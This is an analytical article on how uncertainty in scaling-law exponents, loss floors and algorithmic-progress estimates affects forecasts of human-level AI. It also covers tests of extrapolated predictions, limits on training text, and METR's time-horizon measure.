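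Cotra moved in the same direction in 2022, after deciding that AI able to automate most AI research might be transformative even if it learned new skills less efficiently than people do. Going from the long-horizon median to the short-horizon median lowers the requirement by seven orders of magnitude. For a change in the exponent alone to have the same effect, with the line fixed at 10¹¹ parameters, q would have to fall from 0.8 to about −1.2, so larger models would need less data than smaller ones.

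## Does exponent uncertainty also affect estimates of algorithmic progress?

Yes. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the extra compute that would have lowered the loss as much as a better method did, and that amount depends on the compute exponent γ. A forecast date depends on both the compute requirement and the rate of algorithmic progress, so an error in γ affects the date in two ways. The two errors partly or wholly offset each other if the forecaster uses the same exponent for both and compute keeps growing at its past rate. If compute growth slows, the net error can change sign.

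### Converting a lower loss into saved compute

Suppose a new training method lowers reducible loss from R to R′ without using more compute. Because R falls as C^(−γ), the old method could match the new one only with more compute, by a factor of

(R/R′)^(1/γ)

A lower scaling exponent γ makes past algorithmic progress look faster, because matching the same cut in loss by scaling alone would take a larger increase in compute. The factor by which compute would have to increase is called the compute-equivalent gain. For a 10 percent cut in reducible loss, the gain is 1.81 if γ is 0.178, as in the refit of the Hoffmann runs, and 1.97 if γ is 0.155, as in the original fit. The gap grows as improvements accumulate, and after ten such cuts the gain is about 370 with the higher exponent and 900 with the lower one.

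### The estimate by Ho and colleagues

The first large estimate for language models came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected published results on three standard test texts and had enough information to use about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Newer models had both better algorithms and more compute, so the team had to separate the two effects statistically. They added a yearly improvement to each term of the Hoffmann law and, in their main version, left out the floor:

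L = (A/N^α) e^(−α_y t) + (B/D^β) e^(−β_y t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Better algorithms have the same effect as increasing parameters at a rate of α_y/α a year and data at a rate of β_y/β a year. The growth rate of effective compute due to algorithms is the sum of these two rates, which have the exponents α and β in their denominators.

The fitted exponents were 0.068 for parameters and 0.040 for data, and the corresponding yearly terms were 0.004 and 0.036. These values imply that algorithms double effective compute about every 8.7 months. The median over bootstrap samples was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3. The split between parameters and data is much less certain than the total, because neither yearly term alone differs significantly from zero.

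The team compared about 90 versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The ten best gave a median of 7.8 months and a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6. The median fell to 3.5 months when the team counted repeated passes over the same text as training data and dropped models for which the number of passes was unknown. A version that used only total compute had an exponent of 0.004 and a doubling time of one to five months. The team rejected it because it predicted poorly, but it shows how a very small exponent leads to a very fast estimated rate of progress.

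The estimated gain from a single innovation depends as much on the loss floor as on the exponent. Ho and colleagues found that the transformer lowered loss by 4.6 percent, which they converted to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. If γ is 0.178, a 4.6 percent cut in reducible loss is equivalent to only a 1.3-fold increase in compute. But their law has no floor, so the 4.6 percent applies to the whole loss. At 10²¹ FLOP under the refitted Hoffmann law, that is about 22 percent of the reducible loss, equivalent to a 4-fold increase in compute. When Ho and colleagues added a floor, their estimated doubling time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but this is a weak test because the fitted floor was close to zero.

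*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) identifies another problem, which is that developers choose how much data to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data and understates progress. It overstates progress if they use less data because they are already ahead. In simulations with a true rate of 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent in a case where developers with better algorithms used more data and 93 percent in a case where they used less.

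Whitfill also compared the data exponent of 0.04 with the 0.37 from controlled experiments, and suggested as a first pass that the estimated rate of progress could be nine times too high. That correction is probably too large, because part of the gap between the exponents comes from the missing floor, and restoring the floor would raise β_y along with β, leaving their ratio about the same. Ho nevertheless called the criticism potentially "quite devastating" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which uses updated data to widen the 2024 estimate's interval to 1.5 to 64 times a year. Ho's own best guess, which includes improvements made after the main training run, is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

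Researchers can estimate algorithmic progress without the exponent by tracking the least compute that reached a fixed level of performance in each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this with benchmark scores and estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The choice of performance level can greatly affect the estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to classify images halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88 percent.

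### Innovations that change the exponent

A single rate of progress assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. This is true only if the old and new methods have the same exponent. If they differ, and both curves approach the same floor, the saving grows with the new method's compute as

C^(γ_new/γ_old − 1)

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how loss falls with training compute for transformers and for LSTMs, the recurrent networks common in language modelling before the transformer. With an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, the compute exponent was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage, meaning how many times as much compute an LSTM needs to reach the same loss, therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.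 The measured advantage was 7.9 times at a reducible loss of 3.4 nats and 29 times at 2.5 nats.

Most other changes hardly affected the exponent. When the team reversed four improvements made to the transformer since 2017, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Together, the four improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.33, although multiplying their separate savings gives 3.55.

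Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of 3,360 times since 2012, compared with about 22,000 times from the trend of Ho and colleagues. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the 3,360 comes from two changes whose benefit grows with compute, the switch to transformers and the switch from Kaplan's allocation of compute to Hoffmann's. The allocation switch is worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute levels. It corrected a badly measured exponent, and researchers count that correction as part of algorithmic progress.

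The total is very sensitive to the gap between the two compute exponents. Changing the gap by 25 percent in either direction, with the curve held fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860 times. Holding the coefficient fixed instead, which is the same as fixing the curve at one FLOP, widens the range to between 17 and 2.16 million times. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers almost five orders of magnitude. The team warns that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

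Ho and colleagues had looked for changing exponents in their own data and judged the effect negligible. But a version of their model that allowed exponents to change over time predicted held-out results almost exactly as well as their main one, so those data can't show whether exponents changed. The controlled experiments are better evidence that exponents can differ, but they don't show how large the effect is at the scale of current models.

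More recent work has found smaller changes in the exponent. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) added layers to transformers partway through training. This reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵. A model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit matched the predicted curve. If both designs have the same loss floor, this trend corresponds to an exponent about 5 percent higher. The random error in γ from the Hoffmann runs is nearly as large, so only a side-by-side comparison could reveal such a difference.

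When exponents differ, the measured rate of progress depends on the method chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of ever-larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency grows by 63 percent a year. Measured against ordinary transformers, it stays at a constant factor of 2 and so does not grow at all. (The constant 2 is doubtful, since Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites estimates of 7 and 20 times that also increase with compute.)

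The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on whether compute is growing. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute increased, but only every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Not all the evidence points to larger gains at larger scales. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000, while improvements shared across developers contributed a factor of only 7.5. The larger figure includes developers' private methods and innovations in particular models, so it doesn't isolate a change in the exponent.

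### Whether the two errors offset each other

Suppose human-level AI requires m tenfold cuts in reducible loss, starting from today's largest model. That takes m/γ orders of magnitude more effective compute. Let physical compute grow by h orders of magnitude a year, and let better methods lower the base-10 logarithm of reducible loss by δ a year at constant compute. Effective compute then grows by h + δ/γ orders of magnitude a year, and the wait is

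years = (m/γ)/(h + δ/γ) = m/(γh + δ)

A lower γ raises both the compute requirement and the inferred rate of algorithmic progress. It still delays the forecast date, because γ multiplies h, but by less than if the rate stayed fixed. For small errors in γ, the fraction of the shift in the date that remains equals physical compute's share of the growth in effective compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that share at slightly under two-thirds since 2014, so about a third of the shift would cancel.

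A second way to infer algorithmic progress is to measure the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) divides the yearly trend in performance by the effect of compute on performance, then subtracts the growth in compute. It measures performance by the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, and finds that efficiency grows by a factor of about 3.5 a year. The same method works for loss. If the logarithm of reducible loss for the largest models falls by τ a year, the logarithm of effective compute must be growing by τ/γ a year. The exponent γ then cancels, and the wait is m/τ.

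This works only if compute keeps growing at its past rate. If growth slows from h to h′, the wait becomes

years = m/(τ − γ(h − h′))

and a lower γ now brings the date forward. It attributes more of the past improvement to algorithms, which the formula assumes will continue to improve after compute slows.

The table applies these formulas to a tenfold cut in reducible loss. Unless stated otherwise, physical compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the historical rate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Algorithmic progress cuts reducible loss by 18 percent a year at constant compute, a rate invented for illustration. When γ is 0.178, this is equivalent to about tripling compute each year.

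| Assumption | Years if γ = 0.178 | Years if γ = 0.155 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 3 times a year whatever γ is | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Efficiency inferred from the 18 percent yearly cut | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Efficiency inferred as a remainder | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Remainder, and compute growth slows to 2 times a year | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Remainder, and compute stops growing | 11.6 | 10.0 |

In the last two rows, algorithms are assumed to improve as fast as before. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that progress depends on the compute available for experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. The wait then doubles to 10.2 years for either exponent.

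*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility, in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they outgrow the available compute. But it adds that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up, and might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

An error in the floor does not cancel in the same way. Suppose today's reducible loss is estimated at 0.16 nats, as for Chinchilla under the refit, but the true floor is one standard error (0.03 nats) lower. Reducible loss is then 0.19 nats, so the same yearly fall in nats is a smaller fraction of it, and a target at a fixed distance above the floor is further away. Even with the remainder method, the wait grows from 5.1 to about 6.5 years.

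The errors also don't offset each other if the compute requirement and the rate of algorithmic progress come from unrelated studies. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites doubling times of 16, 9 and 8 months from three earlier papers, two of them on computer vision. The table's first row applies to a forecaster who combines such a rate with the Hoffmann exponents, but the forecaster also has to add the uncertainty in the rate itself. With γ at 0.178, the 95 percent interval for the doubling time from Ho and colleagues, 4.5 to 14.3 months, gives waits of 4.0 to 6.5 years. That range is about three times as wide as the gap between the waits for the two exponents in the first row.

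Innovations that change the exponent can also be counted twice. The Hoffmann law describes transformers with a good allocation of compute, so a compute requirement based on it already includes the two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction. A forecast that then applies a historical rate of progress measured from LSTMs counts those gains again. The remaining gains in the reconstruction amount to a factor of only 2.6 over the whole period, though this excludes improvements in training data.

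*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that does include data. The researchers trained models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared their benchmark scores. Compute efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, mostly because of better data. All the recipes were for transformers, so the result avoids the double counting, but some improvements may matter more at scales larger than the experiment covered. Using this rate instead of 3 times a year lengthens the wait for γ = 0.178 from 5.1 years to 6.9.

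## How far beyond the fitted runs have scaling laws predicted correctly?

Developers have predicted the results of large training runs from runs with 300 to 10,000 times less compute, or 2.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. The best-documented forecast missed the final loss by no more than 0.2 percent. Forecasts of human-level AI extrapolate much further. Convergence Analysis's median compute requirements, 10³³ to 10³⁶ FLOP, are 11.5 to 14.5 orders of magnitude above the largest IsoFLOP budget in the Hoffmann study.

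### Predictions made in advance

The longest extrapolation tested, reported in 2023, was OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began and reported that it was very accurate. It also forecast GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test, using models with up to a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI did not publish the exponent, GPT-4's compute or the size of the error, so the result can't confirm any particular exponent.

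Meta extrapolated nearly as far with Llama 3 in 2024. Its scaling runs used up to 10²² FLOP, and its largest model used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as much. Meta predicted the probability that the large model would assign to correct answers on a set of school science questions, then converted this into a forecast score, which was slightly too low. The conversion also relied on Meta's older Llama 2 models, some of which had used far more compute than the scaling runs, so only the probability was extrapolated purely from small runs.

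The Delphi models provide a more informative test because their data are public. Will Held and colleagues at Marin, an open project for developing language models, fitted a scaling law to runs of up to about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and published a forecast for a 10²³ FLOP run in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the final model, with 25 billion parameters and 628 billion training tokens, had a loss within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

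That is accurate enough to narrow the range of plausible exponents. The two invented curves with compute exponents of 0.18 and 0.16, which were almost indistinguishable up to 10²² FLOP, differ by about 0.018 nats at 10²³, or 0.9 percent of the loss. A result within 0.2 percent of one curve would rule out the other and, if the formula is right, narrow γ to within roughly 0.005. The prediction could have failed, since Mlodozeniec and Frei found that fits to small runs, including Delphi's, can disagree about compute by a factor of at least 14 when extrapolated this far.

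The training recipe probably helped the prediction succeed by avoiding the bend in the scaling curve that a single learning rate can cause. Marin set the learning rate for every compute budget with a fixed rule that includes a correction lowering it for longer runs. For the largest run, this correction alone reduced the learning rate to about a fifth of its reference value.

Marin then tried a different design, a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The team forecast a loss of 2.252, and the actual loss was lower. A lower loss means a better model, but the difference still counts as a forecast error.

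Scaling laws can also extrapolate accurately in domains other than language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted one to models of particle collisions, using 136 combinations of model size and compute budget. It then predicted the losses of five models trained afterwards, the largest with 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The worst prediction was off by 0.66 percent.

### Failures over shorter distances

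Other laws have failed much closer to their data. The *Skaling* team tested a low-compute way to choose runs, training small models on many amounts of data and larger models on only a little. On Meta's grid, these runs used 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. The team then predicted three runs of about 10²² FLOP, each using at least 15 times as much compute as any run in the fit. *Skaling* reports an average error of 14.6 percent for the Hoffmann formula and 1.2 percent for the team's own. The Hoffmann formula had already missed held-out runs inside the grid's range by 2.2 percent, a sign that it might extrapolate poorly.

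The original Hoffmann runs are harder to predict than Delphi's. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted formulas to 221 of them, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, and predicted 23 larger ones. The average error was 1.34 percent for a power law and 0.79 percent for a formula that lets the line curve. The largest models were only about four times the size of the largest in the fit. Part of the error comes from the recovered data, which don't include each run's learning-rate schedule.

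*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) tested a law that covers repeated and paraphrased text. It used models of 14 and 30 million parameters to predict the loss of models of 60 to 600 million, with up to 64 passes over the same data. The typical error was about 8 percent, compared with 5 percent on the fitted runs. The paper concludes that the law transfers cleanly. The law may be accurate enough to help a developer decide how often to reuse text, but an 8 percent error on a loss of 2 nats is 0.16 nats, as much as Chinchilla's entire reducible loss under the refitted Hoffmann law.

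| Test | Distance beyond the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10,000 times the compute | No figure published |
| Llama 3 | 3,800 times the compute | Score slightly too low |
| Delphi | 300 times the compute | Within 0.2% |
| *Predict before you train* (particle physics) | Up to 113 times the compute | 0.26% on average |
| Meta's cheap grid, Hoffmann formula | At least 15 times the compute | 14.6% on average |
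| Meta's cheap grid, Skaling formula | At least 15 times the compute | 1.2% on average |
| Hoffmann runs, power law | Up to 4 times the parameters | 1.34% on average |
| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 2 to 20 times the parameters | About 8% |

Across these studies, errors are not consistently larger for predictions further beyond the fitted runs, which suggests that consistent training and a suitable formula matter at least as much as distance. Within a single study, distance clearly matters. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool for a later stage of training, the predictions for 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP get worse when users lower the largest budget in the fit.

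The published record may also overstate how accurate these forecasts are, because developers have little reason to announce failed ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 literature survey by Li and colleagues, which found that scaling-law estimates were hard to reproduce and that those built from small models were unreliable. Registering forecasts in advance, as Marin did, is the best remedy for selective reporting. Zhao and Ren also recommend checking whether a law's errors drift in one direction as scale increases, which can reveal a changing slope or floor before anyone pays for the large run.

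### Turning an error in loss into an error in compute

An error of 1 percent sounds small, but most of the loss is the floor, which compute can't remove. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats, of which 0.1 is reducible. An error of 1 percent is 0.02 nats, or 20 percent of the reducible loss. Making up a shortfall of that size takes

1.2^(1/γ) ≈ 2.8

times as much compute if γ is 0.178. In general, if the actual loss is higher than predicted by ΔL, the factor is (1 + ΔL/R)^(1/γ), where R is the predicted reducible loss. The same error in loss therefore costs more compute the closer the model is to the floor.

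The next table applies this formula to compute-optimal models under the refitted Hoffmann law, assuming the fitted floor is exactly right. The last row is the Direct Approach target from the earlier worked example.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted reducible loss (nats) | Extra compute if loss is 0.2% too high | Extra compute if loss is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.21 | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
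| 10²⁷ | 0.042 | 1.6 times | 8 times |
| 10^32.5 | 0.0044 | 30 times | About 10,000 times |

Delphi's 0.2 percent error barely affects the compute estimate at 10²³ FLOP, but the same percentage error at the target would change the estimate by a factor of 30. There is also no reason to expect the error to stay at 0.2 percent over another 9.5 orders of magnitude.

A model's abilities can also remain uncertain even when its loss is forecast well. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the largest Delphi model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 25.9 percent of them. A standard fit to the accuracy of models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP missed by 13 percentage points, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only to 12. Accuracy had stayed near zero until about 10²² FLOP, so the smaller models' results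 showed almost no trend to extrapolate.

### From the largest runs of 2026 to the requirement

Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, but newer models have probably passed it. The New York Times put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates about the same figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, based on the compute a developer could get from 300 megawatts of AI chips in three months.

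A requirement of 10³³ FLOP is six orders of magnitude above 10²⁷, and one of 10³⁶ is nine. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, closing the gap would take about nine to thirteen years without better algorithms. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online after GPT-6 Astra, but a fourfold increase in chips is only 0.6 orders of magnitude.

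Larger data centres alone could not close the gap. With the chips in the LessWrong estimate, a three-month run of 10³³ FLOP would draw about 230 terawatts, more than ten times the world's total energy use. Forecasters therefore count on more efficient chips, longer runs and better algorithms. The compute requirements are based on algorithms from about 2022. If efficiency has tripled every year since then, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP today is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with the 2022 algorithms. The gap in effective compute would then be four to seven orders of magnitude.

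Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach the target, but they also make scaling laws fitted to older methods less relevant. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP could in principle test the Hoffmann law 5.5 orders of magnitude beyond its largest IsoFLOP budget, further than any test so far. But the run would have to use the original data and training recipe, which current developers have long since replaced. Marin's mixture-of-experts model is a small-scale example of how a new design can require a new forecast.

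### Whether there is enough text

The Hoffmann law assumes that every training token is new. In the Direct Approach example, the refitted law requires 2 × 10¹⁶ (20,000 trillion) tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people is roughly 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error. The example would therefore require more than sixty times the estimated stock.

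With 300 trillion tokens, each used once, even an infinitely large model would miss the target of 0.0044 nats, because the data term of the refitted law alone is about 0.0105 nats. The judge in the example would identify that model's text after about 9,000 tokens instead of 21,000.

This conclusion depends heavily on the data exponent, β. Under the refit with the five outliers, the same stock of text leaves a data term of only 0.0036 nats, so a very large model could only just reach the target. With Hoffmann's original exponents, reaching the target takes 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens, thousands of times the stock. An error in β can therefore change whether more compute is enough or developers need a new source of data, which can't be determined from a compute requirement alone.

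Developers can repeat training text, but the benefit is limited. Because compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text, *Pre-training under infinite compute* studies how best to train when data is fixed and compute is unlimited. Adding more passes and more parameters made models overfit, meaning that they learned details of the training text that did not help on new text. The Hoffmann formula can't describe this, because its predicted loss always falls as N grows. Raising weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, to 30 times its usual strength fixed the problem. Loss then fell as a power law in model size again, but towards a floor set by the limited data.

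Another option is to have a language model write new text or paraphrase existing text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found that models trained on repeated text and models trained on paraphrases fell on the same curve relating loss to performance on other tasks. A given reduction in loss therefore seems to improve performance on those tasks equally, whether it comes from paraphrasing or repetition. This is encouraging, but the models had at most 600 million parameters. Filling a sixtyfold gap would require repeated or synthetic tokens to be nearly as useful as new ones on average, which these experiments don't establish.

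### Bends near the floor

The reducible-loss line bends near the floor only if the fitted floor, E, is wrong. An error of 0.03 nats (one standard error) is hard to detect in the Hoffmann runs, but the refit predicts a reducible loss of only 0.042 nats for a compute-optimal model at 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true floor were 0.03 nats higher and the fitted curve were otherwise right, the model's loss would be noticeably above the forecast, and the line would flatten well before the target.

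Leaving out the loss floor is worse. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* includes a fit without a floor for comparison, but warns that this fit predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

Loss could also fall faster than a fitted power law predicts. Zhao and Ren describe a simplified model in which text contains many separate features, and a learner masters each one the first time it appears. Rarer features matter less, and the loss from those not yet seen falls as a power law in the amount of data. If the number of features is finite, a large enough dataset will contain almost all of them, and the remaining loss then falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law. Real learners need more than one example of most things, and nobody knows whether text has a finite number of features or how much data it would take to cover almost all of them.

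## Do forecasts based on measured capabilities avoid the problem?

Forecasts based on measured capabilities avoid only part of the problem. They don't need a loss exponent, but they do need the slope of some other trend, and estimates of that slope vary with the period and the measure used. They usually extrapolate over a much shorter distance than forecasts based on loss, so plausible errors in the slope tend to move the forecast date by a year or two. By comparison, correcting the Hoffmann exponents moved one Direct Approach forecast by ten years.

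### From loss to task success

Forecasting a model's capabilities from its loss requires knowing how success on tasks depends on loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of the tasks (39 percent) had scores that rose smoothly as loss fell, following a curve that a simple transformation of the loss turns into a straight line. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or stayed flat before jumping.

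The relationship also depends on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering test. The RedPajama models reached good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the order reversed when it was measured on computer code. Some of the irregularity, however, comes from experiments that cover a narrow range of losses. One reading test showed no trend across models with similar losses but did show one across a set with a wider range. The 39 percent figure therefore describes current practice, and better methods might raise it.

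*Small-Scale Experiments* cites a more encouraging 2025 result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Loss tracked ability across changes in model size, architecture and even vocabulary, as long as the training data stayed the same. A developer planning the next run can reasonably assume that it will, but someone forecasting many years ahead can't.

Researchers can also skip loss and predict scores directly from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted this formula to models with 20 training tokens per parameter:

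−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero. A and α vary by test, and α here is not the parameter exponent. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. They argue that predicting loss first and then accuracy compounds the errors of both steps. However, they used only runs that scored at least five points above chance, so the method can't predict when models will begin to succeed at a task.

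The new formula also has an exponent, α, and a small error in it can greatly change the compute forecast, as with the old formula. Raising accuracy from 90 to 99 percent means cutting −ln Q by a factor of 10.5. This would take about 2,500 times as much compute if α were 0.30, and about 12,000 times as much if α were 0.25.

### What the pretraining law leaves out

The Hoffmann law describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions or working programs. This can make a model much better at solving problems without lowering its loss on web text. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably did not start from a substantially better pretrained model. If so, OpenAI may have expected more from reinforcement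 learning than from further pretraining.

Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

The law also leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers, so two systems with the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in what they can do. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning or attempt a problem many times. Krajewski and colleagues measured the chance that at least one of k attempts at a programming problem would succeed. The negative logarithm of that chance fell as a power law in k, and faster for models with more training compute. Extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the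 successful one, which is easy for a program with automatic tests and hard for a business plan.

### Whether small exponents mean poor returns

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that scaling laws show extremely poor returns. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. With Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.050, compute must grow as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times as much compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew that fast.

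The 20th power applies to the whole loss. For reducible loss, the refit of the Hoffmann runs gives a power of 5.6, which is still steep. No amount of compute could halve a loss of 3 nats, because the refit has a floor of 1.82 nats. Ord's point about loss therefore holds under either law.

But a small improvement in loss can have a large practical effect, as Ord also recognises. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Under the refit, that increase only halves the reducible loss, yet both models were clear improvements. Financial returns could also grow much faster than technical measures of quality.

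This could happen if, for example, an AI agent fails a task whenever it gets any step wrong. With a 1 percent chance of error at each step, it has an even chance of completing 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent raises its accuracy per step by less than one percentage point, but lets it complete about 690 steps with the same odds. Real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, so the actual relationship between accuracy and task length is less simple.

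Whether returns look poor also depends on the scale used to measure ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. Without equal steps, a straight line on a graph of ability can't show whether progress is steady, speeding up or slowing down. This problem affects the two measures forecasters now use most in place of loss.

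### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score using item-response theory, a method that jointly estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty. In this method, the chance of success depends on the difference between ability and difficulty, so it can be used to compare systems that took different tests.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that the index is not tied to any outside measure, which makes it broad but hard to interpret. A forecaster can extrapolate the score but has to decide separately what score would count as human-level AI.

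The recent rate of progress is also uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A score ten years away at the old pace would be five years away at twice that pace, and between 3.3 and 7.7 years away across the range. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

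### METR's time horizon

METR's own measure has a more intuitive unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on about 230 software tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI system typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

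p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b is a slope that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which a system succeeds 80 percent of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/b). The exponent is the reciprocal of the slope, just as a compute requirement depends on the reciprocal of a scaling exponent. If b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, and if b is 0.6, it is a tenth.

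In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much its results depended on modelling choices. Many of the note's examples concern Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 12 hours.

| Choice | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken term that made the fitted curves too shallow | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
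| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, generally within 5 to 10% for others |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower for leading models, but possibly 0 to 60% |
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two either way |

Because of the curve's shape, better performance on short tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Under the formula, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and it then crosses 50 percent at a longer task length.

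Task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest task lengths are probably overestimates, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this noise and using only private tasks lowered the estimated time horizon of Opus 4.6 to between 5.1 and 5.6 hours under four different curves, though METR warns against relying on the exact figures.

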